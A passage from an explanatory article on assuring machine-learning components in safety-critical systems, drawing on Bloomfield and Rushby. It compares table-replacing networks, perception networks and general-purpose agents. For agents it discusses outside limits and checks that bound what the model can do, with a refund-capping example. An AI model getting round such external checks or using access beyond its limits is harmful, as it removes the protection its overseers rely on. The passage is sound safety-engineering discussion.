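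The effort put into assurance also has to match the safety claim being made. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assuring an aviation system at level A typically costs more than developing it. They consider red teams, groups of testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, suitable for a first look at whether a model could help build weapons, but far from sufficient for such a large risk.

### A guide for three components

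The choice depends mainly on whether engineers can state the correct output and whether something simpler can catch a wrong one.

| | Network replacing a known table | Perception network in a fixed domain | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with | The existing software standard | Existing standards for the system and its conventional code | A hazard analysis of the product that contains the model |
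| Add | A check of every table entry | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a car, AMLAS elsewhere | Limits on access, and checks outside the model |
| Main evidence | Agreement with the table | Error rates for each scenario, and tests of the guard | Tests of the limits and checks, and monitoring in use |
| Refuse if | Nobody has validated the table | Nothing can catch the most dangerous errors | It can do serious, irreversible harm that nothing would stop |

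If a neural network replaces a table, such as one used for collision avoidance, the table is a complete specification of what the network should do. The main reason for new methods, the lack of such a specification, therefore does not apply. The first edition of ARP6983 will still exclude the network from the two highest assurance levels, and a compressed table may make the network unnecessary.

The most useful early question about a perception network is what conventional sensors could catch if it failed. If they could catch too little, changing the task may be easier than improving the network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of a road shared with cars and pedestrians. The bus would then not need sophisticated perception to be safe. After release, developers should treat near misses and unfamiliar objects as reasons to reopen the design,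 as Dietterich recommends.

A general-purpose agent is easier to approve when its developer restricts what it can do. If a shop's refund agent can only propose payments, and a conventional program caps each one at the order price, existing methods can limit the loss. No current standard supports a strong claim that an agent with free access to a company's email, bank account and servers is safe. The safety case for such an agent should list the harms that only the model's good behaviour prevents. Whoever approves the agent can then openly accept each of those risks or remove the access that creates it.
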